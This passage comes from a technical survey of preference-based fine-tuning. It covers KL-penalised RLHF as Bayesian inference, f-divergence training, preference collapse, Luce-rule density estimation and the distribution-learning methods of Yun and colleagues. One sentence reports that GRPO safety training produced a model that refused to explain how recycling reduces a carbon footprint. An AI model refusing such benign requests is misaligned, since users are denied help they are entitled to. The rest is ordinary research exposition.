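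The target in the last row comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They started with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and they wanted to raise this to 50%. No single biography is balanced or unbalanced, so a reward model that scores one response at a time can't measure whether the policy has reached this goal. If it rewarded biographies of women, the policy with the highest average reward would write only about women.

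Khalifa and colleagues instead look for the distribution closest to the original model among all those that meet the constraint:

$$p=\arg\min_{c}\;\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim c}[\phi(y)]=0.5$$

$\phi(y)$ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. The solution multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by a factor $e^\lambda$ and then normalises. To raise the share of these biographies from 7.4% to 50%, the factor has to be $0.926/0.074$, or about 12.5. The biographies within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the target is as varied within each group as GPT-2 was.

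This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, so a per-response reward combined with the KL penalty can also produce the 50% target. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 0.25 for each biography of a woman would achieve it. But the right reward depends on how often the model writes about women before training, and the same reward would take a model that starts at 20% to 76%. The developer's goal is the 50% constraint, and the reward is only a setting that happens to meet it for one model.

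To find $\lambda$, the method draws many texts from the original model, weights each by $e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$ and adjusts $\lambda$ until the weighted share is right. It then trains a policy to minimise forward KL by drawing texts from a sampling distribution $q$, at first the original model, and raising the log-probability of each text in proportion to $p(y)/q(y)$. The policy replaces $q$ whenever it gets closer to the target than $q$ is. Near the target, the ratio is close to 1 for every text and the updates cancel on average. Under plain reward maximisation, they don't cancel until only the best texts are left.

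The trained policy wrote about women roughly 36% of the time, a large improvement that still fell well short of 50%. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues set four shares at once:

| Profession | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The target is an explicit formula that gives the requested shares almost exactly, so we can tell that the error came from the network failing to match it. With only a reward and a penalty, a developer who got 36% would not know whether to change the reward or train for longer.

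### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply the same reasoning to RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward produces only the highest-scoring response or responses, an outcome they call distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward model and perfect exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the collapsed policy is optimal under this training objective.

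With the penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their values of $e^r$ are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing these values by 2.5 gives 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which can be treated as the probabilities that a reviewer accepts each answer. If answers are drawn from the reference policy and the rejected ones are discarded, the accepted answers occur in the proportions 0.10, 0.18 and 0.24. These normalise to (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$. The optimum at $\beta=0.1$ is the distribution that remains if ten such reviewers must all accept the answer independently, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 is equivalent to counting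 the same reward model's judgement ten times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that defining the target distribution and approximating it are separate steps, and that either can fail on its own. Training is one way to approximate the target, but filtering a model's output, as the reviewer does here, approximates the same posterior without changing the model.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that the divergence must be what makes RLHF succeed, because maximising reward without minimising a divergence makes the text degenerate, whereas minimising a divergence works without maximising reward, as in Khalifa's experiments and in ordinary supervised training.

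The mathematics is sound, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which reuses it for AI agents, calls it a known result. The causal claim is weaker, because it assumes that real training gets close to $\pi^*$. Bai and colleagues stopped training long before that point, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which otherwise endorses the Bayesian reading, makes the same point about the penalty. Stopping early keeps a policy near its prior but does not guarantee that training has updated it on the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little help in choosing training settings.

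### What the choice of divergence changes

Go and colleagues studied how much the choice of divergence matters when the policy can't match its target exactly. Their method works with any f-divergence, a measure that compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Examples include both directions of KL, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (which compares each distribution with the average of the two).

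For any of these, with target $p$ and a suitable convex function $f$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[f'\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

This is the REINFORCE update with $-f'$ in place of the reward. The "reward" now depends on how common the response already is, and it's the same for every response once the policy matches the target. The following values show how strongly each divergence pushes a response up or down, after subtracting a constant so that a perfect match gives 0:

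| Divergence | Target probability 100 times the policy's | Target probability one hundredth of the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | +3.9 | −0.7 |

Forward KL is very sensitive to responses that the policy gives much less probability than the target does, so a few chance samples of them can dominate an update and make training noisy. Under reverse KL, the penalty for an unwanted response grows without limit as its target probability falls towards zero, so the policy narrows to its most probable responses.

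Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on thirteen tasks. Most of the tasks used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the targets included positive sentiment, particular words, balanced biographies, summaries that name only people and places from the source, and code that compiles. On the sentiment task, which used the RLHF target with $\beta=0.1$, minimising reverse KL produced the most positive text but also the least varied, as measured by entropy. It achieved the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Minimising any of the other three reduced all four.

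Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference best but reduced diversity, while forward KL preserved more diversity but satisfied the preference less well. Jensen-Shannon was usually a good compromise. It often ended up closer to the target than forward KL did, even as measured by forward KL, probably because its updates were less noisy. Larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, satisfied the preference better, but the order of the divergences stayed the same. These models are tiny by current standards, and although Go and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for much larger ones, this remains an extrapolation.

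Another version of the experiment used a policy with the same architecture as the target, so that it could represent the target. The policy trained with reverse KL still lost a lot of entropy early in training, but then recovered and spread out over the rest of the target. This suggests that the policies in the main experiments lost variety both because the network couldn't fit the target and because training ended while the policy was still narrow.

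*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same family of divergences to separate higher-reward responses from lower-reward ones. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the method splits them into those with above-average and below-average rewards. Training then increases an estimate of the divergence between the two sets. On a standard test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems scored between 61.2% and 61.9% with the six versions tested, against 60.6% with ordinary GRPO. Gains of this size appeared in most of the paper's settings but not all.

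Haldar and colleagues prove that, with the usual choices of function, their policy eventually gives only responses with the maximum reward. Their method therefore uses divergences to reach the outcome Korbak and colleagues wanted to avoid. That outcome is reasonable for a mathematics problem. But when they trained for safety with a learned reward model, ordinary GRPO produced a model that refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Mixing in a loss on recorded preferences largely prevented such failures, although training on the preferences alone did about as well.

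### When 60% of people prefer A

None of these targets has to reflect how many people prefer each response. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model puts A's score $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, above B's. Here is how often the optimal policy gives A:

| Objective | Reference gives A 50% of the time | Reference gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 100% | 100% |
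| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 27% |
| Reward plus entropy | 60% | 60% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes the mismatch between the policy's probabilities and people's preferences to the KL penalty, and calls the extreme case preference collapse. In that case, even if the reward model correctly learns that 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the trained policy almost never gives the second answer. The paper proposes preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a term that makes the policy's probabilities agree with the preferences.

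In this example, the entropy of the policy does the job:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

That is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to any number of answers, so A gets $1.5/2.5=60\%$. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term, weighted by $\beta$, but it also pulls the policy towards the reference policy. This is why the last two rows of the table differ when the reference favours B. The weight matters just as much, since an entropy term with a weight of 0.1 would give A 98% of the time, as a small $\beta$ does with a reference that gives both answers equal probability.

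For the three answers in the running example, the matching policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whatever the reference policy. The simple recipe is harder to use on real text. Nearly all possible strings of a hundred tokens are gibberish, and there are so many that together they would get almost all the probability unless each scored hundreds of points below a sensible response. Training a reward model on comparisons between fluent responses doesn't teach it to score gibberish that low. In RLHF the reference policy already makes gibberish very unlikely, so a method for real text can't drop it altogether.

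### Preferences as samples from a distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, arrive at the same distribution from the labeller's side. Psychologists have long used the Luce choice rule, under which a person has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over outcomes and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

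$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $r=\log p^*$. If labellers behave this way, a reward model trained on enough comparisons learns $\log p^*$ up to a constant. Training a reward model is then density estimation, which means recovering a distribution from data, except that the data are comparisons instead of samples. Dumoulin and colleagues checked this with a simulated labeller whose preferences had two peaks on a line, and the reward model had recovered both peaks after 32,768 comparisons.

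They also point out that nobody needs reinforcement learning to turn such a reward model into a policy. If the policy's own log-probability serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss reaches its minimum when the policy equals $p^*$. DPO is close to this but measures the score relative to the reference policy. Given labellers who follow the Luce rule, it converges to

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

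This equals $p^*$ only in special cases, such as $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference. But if labellers judge how much a response improves on what the reference policy would normally write, DPO recovers their target distribution. The same comparisons can therefore imply different targets, and the data can't be used to determine which is right. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues make a related claim in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution behind the preference data.

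The Luce rule is doubtful for text. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so long responses have low probabilities even under a distribution that mostly produces them. Dumoulin and colleagues built a simulated labeller from a language model that writes only long sentences, and under the Luce rule it preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. Correcting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5%.

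Assuming a single labeller can do more damage. In their main example, one person likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Suppose their implicit preferences are as follows:

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Second person | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Policy learned from their pooled choices | 34% | 33% | 34% |

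The first person picks iced over lukewarm 91% of the time and the second does so 10% of the time. If each makes half the comparisons, iced beats lukewarm only 50.5% of the time, and hot beats lukewarm at the same rate. The best single distribution is therefore nearly even, and the policy serves lukewarm coffee about a third of the time to two people who hardly ever want it. The Bradley-Terry model fits these pooled choices perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

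Dumoulin and colleagues saw the same thing in a language model. They pooled the choices of two simulated labellers, one built from a model of short sentences and the other from a model of long ones. The resulting policy wrote many medium-length sentences, which neither labeller favoured. When all comparisons came from one labeller who liked both short and long sentences, the policy learned to write both. Allowing for two hidden labellers solved the problem in the coffee example but not in the language model.

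More data also cannot settle whether a 60% preference for A means the policy should give A 60% of the time. If the choice is between two styles of poem, matching that split seems fair to the minority. If the question is factual and 40% of labellers picked the wrong answer, a policy that matches them will be wrong 40% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues themselves say that the distribution behind people's choices isn't necessarily a good policy.

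### How much variety training removes, and why

According to Korbak and colleagues, researchers have seen reward maximisation make text less fluent or less varied in tasks including translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation. Researchers can measure variety in several ways. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Distinct-n counts the different words or phrases within a text. Self-BLEU measures how much a policy's samples overlap, which reveals a policy that writes the same well-formed sentence again and again.

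In one extreme case, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write very positive text and drew 10,000 samples from each policy. A policy trained by REINFORCE to find the most probable positive text produced the same sentence, a thank-you to readers for supporting journalism, all 10,000 times. A policy trained by the method of Ziegler and colleagues, which uses PPO with a KL penalty, produced that sentence 4,418 times and one other sentence 3,560 times. Across 17 tasks of this kind, distributional control produced the most diverse text overall, while the PPO policies got slightly higher rewards.

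The KL-penalised target can't explain the repetition in the PPO run. The reward was 1 for positive text and 0 for anything else, so under $\pi^*$ all positive texts keep their relative probabilities. For one sentence to make up 44% of the output, it would have had to make up at least 44% of GPT-2's positive output already. The target was varied enough, but training failed to reach it. With a finely graded reward model and a small $\beta$, however, the target itself is narrow, so a better algorithm would only reach it faster.

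The labels are another possible cause. People may favour familiar phrasing even when an unusual response is just as good (typicality bias). Suppose this adds $0.1\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to every score. At $\beta=0.1$, dividing by $\beta$ turns the bonus into an extra factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the optimal policy is proportional to the square of the reference probabilities when answers are equally good. Three such answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A policy that matched the labellers' choices exactly would also copy the bias, but at a weight of 1 the bias would have much less effect.

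These causes call for different remedies: a longer run or another divergence, a larger $\beta$, or better labels. A developer can't tell from low diversity alone which one is needed.

Low diversity is not always a fault, because some tasks call for a single answer. Someone looking for the shortest route through a maze or the correct dose of a drug doesn't need a sample from a range of answers, and an agent usually needs to choose the best action available. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for a single best output in translation and summarisation, but reply that a full distribution still shows how certain the model is, and that some methods need it. For example, a system can solve a problem many times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the attempts can differ.

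Even when people want variety, staying close to the original model is only one way to get it. A user who asks for ten different story ideas wants a good set of ten, and a developer could reward the whole set for being varied. This would target the goal more directly than a KL penalty, since the original model's output may have the wrong kind of variety, as the biographies did. But the developer would have to write or learn a reward for sets of responses, whereas the original model's distribution is already available.

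## Yun et al., 2025: alignment as learning a distribution from preferences

If comparisons are evidence about a target distribution, a training method should get closer to that distribution as the comparisons accumulate. Yun, Kim and colleagues built three methods on this principle, including preference distillation, and proved that each converges under certain conditions. They first released the paper as *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025) and later revised it as *Beyond RLHF*. Several win rates changed between the two versions, and the result of one comparison reversed.

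### A penalty that should fade with more data

Statisticians often fit a model by minimising a loss plus a penalty for straying from a prior guess. The penalty matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people prefer A to B, and starts with a guess of one half, weighted as ten comparisons. If A wins 8 of 10 real comparisons, the estimate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. If A wins 800 of 1,000, the estimate is 805 out of 1,010, which is almost the observed 80%.

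The RLHF objective has the same form, with the negative reward as the loss and $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty. By the same logic, $\beta$ should shrink as the data grow. But Yun and colleagues point out that the loss alone favours a deterministic policy, and only the KL penalty prevents this. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference policy however many comparisons there are.

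In the running example, people's choices between A, B and C fit the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the reference policy gives the three answers with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). If the proportions are the target, this is how close each objective comes:

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| RLHF, β = 0.335 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
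| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Reward plus entropy, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

RLHF gets very close to the target at $\beta=0.335$, but no value of $\beta$ reaches it exactly, because matching the ratio of A to C requires $\beta=0.338$ and matching the ratio of B to C requires $\beta=0.369$. RLHF gets this close only because the reference policy happens to suit the target. If the reference policy gave the answers with probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), no value of $\beta$ would raise the probability of B above 10%. Preference matching replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term of weight 1 and reaches the target exactly.

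The complaint matters only to a developer who wants a target like this. One who wants only the best answer gets it from a perfect reward model with $\beta=0$. Korbak and colleagues interpret RLHF as Bayesian inference, which also gives a reason to keep the penalty, since the reference policy is the prior that makes fluent text likely.

### Preference odds as a power of target probabilities

Yun and colleagues assume that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ exists and that people's choices depend on it as follows:

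$$\frac{P(a\succ b\mid x)}{P(b\succ a\mid x)}=\Big(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

The left side is the odds of preferring $a$ to $b$, which equal the ratio of the two target probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$ this is the Luce choice rule that Dumoulin and colleagues used. It is also a Bradley-Terry model in which the score of a response is $\gamma\ln\pi^*$. A reward model $\hat R$ trained in the usual way estimates this score up to a constant, so it implies an estimate of the target:

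$$\tilde\pi(a\mid x)\propto e^{\hat R(x,a)/\gamma}$$

DPO derives a link between rewards and policies from the RLHF objective. Yun et al. assume this link from the start, and use $\pi^*$ to mean the target distribution rather than the RLHF optimum.

The choice of $\gamma$ has a large effect on the target. This is how many times more probable the preferred response has to be:

| Share of people who prefer it | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
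|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 71% | 2.5 | 9,500 | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹⁵ |

All three columns predict exactly the same choices, so no number of comparisons can show which $\gamma$ is right. Yun and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as a setting that developers choose, typically between 0 and 1.

At $\gamma=0.1$, the target distribution over the three answers assigns A a probability of 99.4%, slightly more than RLHF does at $\beta=0.1$. A policy that learns this target perfectly still encodes how often people choose C over A (two times in seven), because we can recover the odds from its log-ratio multiplied by $\gamma$. But it produces C only about once in 10,000 responses. Assuming a target distribution therefore doesn't by itself make a policy's answers varied. The developer still has to choose how varied they should be, by setting $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$.

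### Three objectives from one assumption

The assumption leads to three ways of training a policy, which differ in the machinery they need:

| Objective | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Closest existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | no | no | DPO |
| Preference distillation | yes | no | REBEL |
| Reverse KL | yes | yes | RLHF |

**Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE)** looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, with a KL penalty added:

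$$\mathcal L_{\text{PMLE}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,a^+,a^-)}-\ln\sigma\Big(\gamma\ln\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi(a^-\mid x)}\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $a^+$ is the preferred response and $a^-$ is the rejected one. DPO subtracts the reference policy's log-ratio inside the logistic function and has no separate penalty. With unlimited comparisons of the three answers, DPO with a strength of 1 converges to (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), while PMLE with $\gamma=1$ and no penalty converges to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

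The penalty covers every response, including those missing from the data. In the earlier example, two policies had the same DPO loss, but the useful one has a KL of 0.77 from the reference and the degenerate one has 1.09, so the penalty favors the useful one. But estimating the penalty requires samples from the policy during training, so PMLE isn't a purely offline method.

Yun and colleagues write that this penalty effectively avoids the degenerate solutions that Fisch and colleagues found for DPO, but a short calculation suggests that it doesn't rule out all of them. When a pair has only one hard label, the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability shrinks. If that probability is a small $\epsilon$, cutting it to zero reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^\gamma$ and raises the penalty by only about $\beta\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)$. For $\gamma$ below 1 and small enough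 $\epsilon$, the reduction is larger, so training can still drive the loser's probability towards zero.

**Preference distillation** begins with a reward model trained on the comparisons. For any pair of responses, the reward model supplies a probability that people would choose $a$ over $b$, which is $\tilde p=\sigma(\hat R(x,a)-\hat R(x,b))$. The policy implies its own probability for the same choice, $p_\pi=\sigma\big(\gamma\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}\big)$. Training brings the two together with a cross-entropy loss:

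$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,a,b)}\Big[-\tilde p\,\ln p_\pi-(1-\tilde p)\ln(1-p_\pi)\Big]$$

In practice, Yun and colleagues add the same KL penalty as in PMLE.

A soft label can change the direction of a training step. Suppose a policy implies a 90% chance that people choose A over C, while the reward model puts the chance at 71%. The slope of the loss with respect to the policy's log-odds is the policy's probability minus the label. With a hard label for A, the slope is $0.90-1=-0.10$, so a gradient descent step raises the policy's 90% further. With the soft label, the slope is $0.90-0.71=+0.19$, so the step lowers it towards 71%.

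One could also draw artificial votes from the reward model and train on them with PMLE. The average push would be the same as with the soft label, since 71% of the votes push up by 0.10 and 29% push down by 0.90. But most individual votes would push the wrong way, and this randomness can hinder training. Votes from a hundred real people on the same pair would also average out correctly, but most datasets have only one vote per pair. The soft label replaces the missing votes, and its accuracy depends on how well the reward model generalises from similar pairs.

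REBEL trains the policy to match score gaps using a squared error. Yun and colleagues argue that there is no clear statistical reason to square these errors rather than, say, take their absolute value, whereas the cross-entropy loss follows from the assumed preference model. A simulation by Sun and colleagues gives some support for cross-entropy: a KL distance between win probabilities beat the squared distance by about six points.

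NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation already used that distance. The remaining difference is where the reference policy appears. NVIDIA's method measures the policy's log-ratios relative to the reference, so its target is the RLHF optimum. In preference distillation, the reference appears only in the penalty. Without the penalty, the three-answer policy would converge to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at $\gamma=1$.

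**Reverse KL minimisation** uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. Substituting the estimated target $\tilde\pi$ into the reverse divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=-\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(y)\big]-H(\pi)+\ln Z$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy. Dropping the constant $\ln Z$, multiplying by $-\gamma$ and subtracting the usual KL penalty leaves an objective to maximise:

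$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(y)\big]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is the RLHF objective. In general its solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\,e^{\hat R(y)/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The exponent on the reference policy is less than 1, which evens out its probabilities. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, each reference probability becomes its square root, so a six-to-one ratio of C to A shrinks to about 2.4 to one. The optimal policy is then (0.26, 0.34, 0.40), compared with (0.14, 0.33, 0.53) for RLHF at $\beta=2$, which also divides the rewards by 2. Yun and colleagues call this prior smoothing and say it helps the policy explore responses the reference rarely gives.

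Directly minimising the forward divergence from $\tilde\pi$ would also fit their aim, but it requires samples from $\tilde\pi$ or its exact probabilities. Both are intractable because $\tilde\pi$ is known only up to the normalising sum $Z$.

### How quickly the estimates should improve

For PMLE, Yun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

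Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training could choose from, and $\lesssim$ hides constants. Ten times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller. According to Yun and colleagues, the earlier analysis they built on would have given a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, which needs a hundred times as much data for the same improvement.

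The proof has four main steps:

1. Maximum likelihood gets the win probabilities nearly right on pairs like those in the data. The average squared error is at most $4\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.
2. Accurate win probabilities imply accurate log-ratios, but only if the preferences aren't too lopsided. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% are less than a point apart, yet the odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1.
3. A coverage coefficient, $C_\Pi$, converts errors on the responses in the data into errors on the responses that the target would produce.
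4. A quadratic approximation turns squared errors in the log-ratios into a bound on KL. This step produces the $1/n$ rate.

The coverage coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the squared error on the target's responses to the squared error on the data's responses. For instance, if an answer makes up half of the target's responses but only 1% of the data's, and the policy is wrong about only that answer, the ratio is about 50.

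Preference distillation on responses from the dataset has the same bound as PMLE. Reverse KL minimisation has a better one:

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac1n\Big[\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}\Big]$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the class of reward models and $C_{\mathcal R}$ is its coverage coefficient. The improvement doesn't come from the direction of the divergence, since Yun and colleagues show that one direction bounds the other up to a constant. It comes from the responses used in training. Reverse KL minimisation needs the dataset's responses only to fit the reward model, which belongs to a smaller class, and then trains the policy on responses from the policy itself.

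Distillation can get some of this advantage from a good base model. Since the reward model can label any pair, a developer can distil on responses drawn from the reference policy instead of the dataset. The bound then becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 n}\Big[C_0\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}+C_{\mathcal R}\ln\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}\Big]$$

where $C_0$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover the target's. A stronger reference model that already writes many of the responses the target would give has a small $C_0$.

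With made-up values of 50 for $C_\Pi$, 10 for $C_{\mathcal R}$, 2 for $C_0$, 100 and 10 for the policy and reward-model logarithms, and $\gamma=1$, the bounds compare like this:

| Method | Bound, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| PMLE | 5,000 / n |
| Distillation on the dataset's responses | 5,000 / n |
| Distillation on the reference policy's responses | 300 / n |
| Reverse KL | 200 / n |

These are only upper bounds on the error, and their hidden constants may differ between methods. A method with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger error, so the proofs can't establish a ranking. PMLE and distillation on a fixed dataset, for example, have the same bound but may perform differently.

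The hidden constants are also enormous, growing roughly like $e^{8R}$, where $R$ limits how far any response's log-probability can be from the average. Responses in the summarisation experiments had up to 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{249}$ strings of that length, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less. If the policy assigns some sensible summary a probability of $10^{-20}$, then $R$ must exceed 260, and $e^{8R}$ has over 900 digits. For text, the theorems therefore give a rate of improvement but no useful guarantee at any realistic dataset size.

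Yun and colleagues acknowledge the exponential dependence and suggest that a KL penalty towards a reference already close to the target might remove it. But their proofs set $\beta$ to zero, while the summarisation experiments all use a penalty. They also ran a small simulation with a known target and ten possible answers to each prompt. They made both the target and the reference nearly uniform, with log-probabilities only a few tenths apart, so $R$ was much smaller than it is for real text.

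The theorems also require realizability, the assumption that the target is one of the policies that training can choose. For distillation and reverse KL, those policies must also include the distribution implied by every possible reward model. Yun and colleagues support this with the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which suggests that reward models form the simpler class. But the same idea also counts against the assumption, because a reward model may recognise a correct proof that no policy of similar size could write, and no such policy could then match the distribution the reward model implies.

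### A target without a reference policy

The target contains no reference policy, so only the preference scores keep gibberish rare, even though gibberish responses far outnumber sensible ones. Preference matching has the same problem, and none of the theorems address it.

Consider again the $10^{249}$ strings of 53 tokens. If there are about five reasonable choices for each token, roughly $10^{37}$ of the strings are sensible, and the rest outnumber them by $10^{212}$ to one. For the sensible strings to get even half the total probability, their scores have to exceed the others' by about 488 times $\gamma$:

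| γ | Score gap needed | Factor 1/γ² in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 10,000 |

A gap of 4.9 means people choose the sensible text 99.3% of the time, which a reward model could plausibly learn. A gap of 488 might describe people's preferences equally well, since hardly anyone would choose gibberish. But people would practically always choose the sensible text whether the gap was 10 or 488, so comparisons can't show which is right.

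A small $\gamma$ avoids this problem but makes the theoretical bound much worse. It also turns slight preferences between good answers into huge differences in probability, such as the factor of $4\times10^{17}$ for a 60% preference at $\gamma=0.01$. With a larger $\gamma$, the KL penalty has to keep gibberish out, so $\beta$ can't go to zero as the data grow, which was the complaint against RLHF.

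The formula also penalises length, as Dumoulin and colleagues found the Luce rule does. Suppose two summaries are equally good, but one has 25 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half under the target. At $\gamma=1$, the formula implies that people prefer the shorter summary by odds of 34 million to one. At $\gamma=0.01$, the odds are only 1.2 to one, which is another reason to choose a small $\gamma$.

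Higuchi and Suzuki, in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, argue that assuming a specific preference model makes alignment methods statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't guarantee convergence to people's true preferences. Their method estimates how much more likely a response is among preferred outputs than among unpreferred ones, without modelling how people choose. The convergence proofs for distribution learning don't resolve this objection, because they assume the preference formula holds. If people's choices form a cycle, or if two groups want opposite things, distribution learning can converge to a distribution that nobody has in mind.

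### What the experiments found

Yun and colleagues tested the three objectives on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the full results from the first version of the paper, and its last column gives the revised win rates for the larger model. "Score" is the average from the trained reward model, and KL measures distance from the reference policy.

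| Method | 1.4B win rate | Score | KL | 2.8B win rate | Score | KL | 2.8B win rate, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.0% | 1.03 | 33.46 | 50.6% | 1.83 | 65.01 | 47.3% |
| PMLE | 46.0% | 1.12 | 19.60 | 48.6% | 1.51 | 30.40 | 49.1% |
| REBEL | 59.5% | 2.60 | 31.67 | 70.1% | 1.85 | 18.34 | 71.0% |
| Preference distillation | 62.5% | 2.61 | 33.31 | 75.8% | 1.82 | 19.44 | 73.8% |
| RLHF | 60.0% | 2.74 | 24.41 | 74.0% | 1.83 | 15.64 | 72.0% |
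| Reverse KL | 61.5% | 2.73 | 23.91 | 74.6% | 1.82 | 15.50 | 73.0% |

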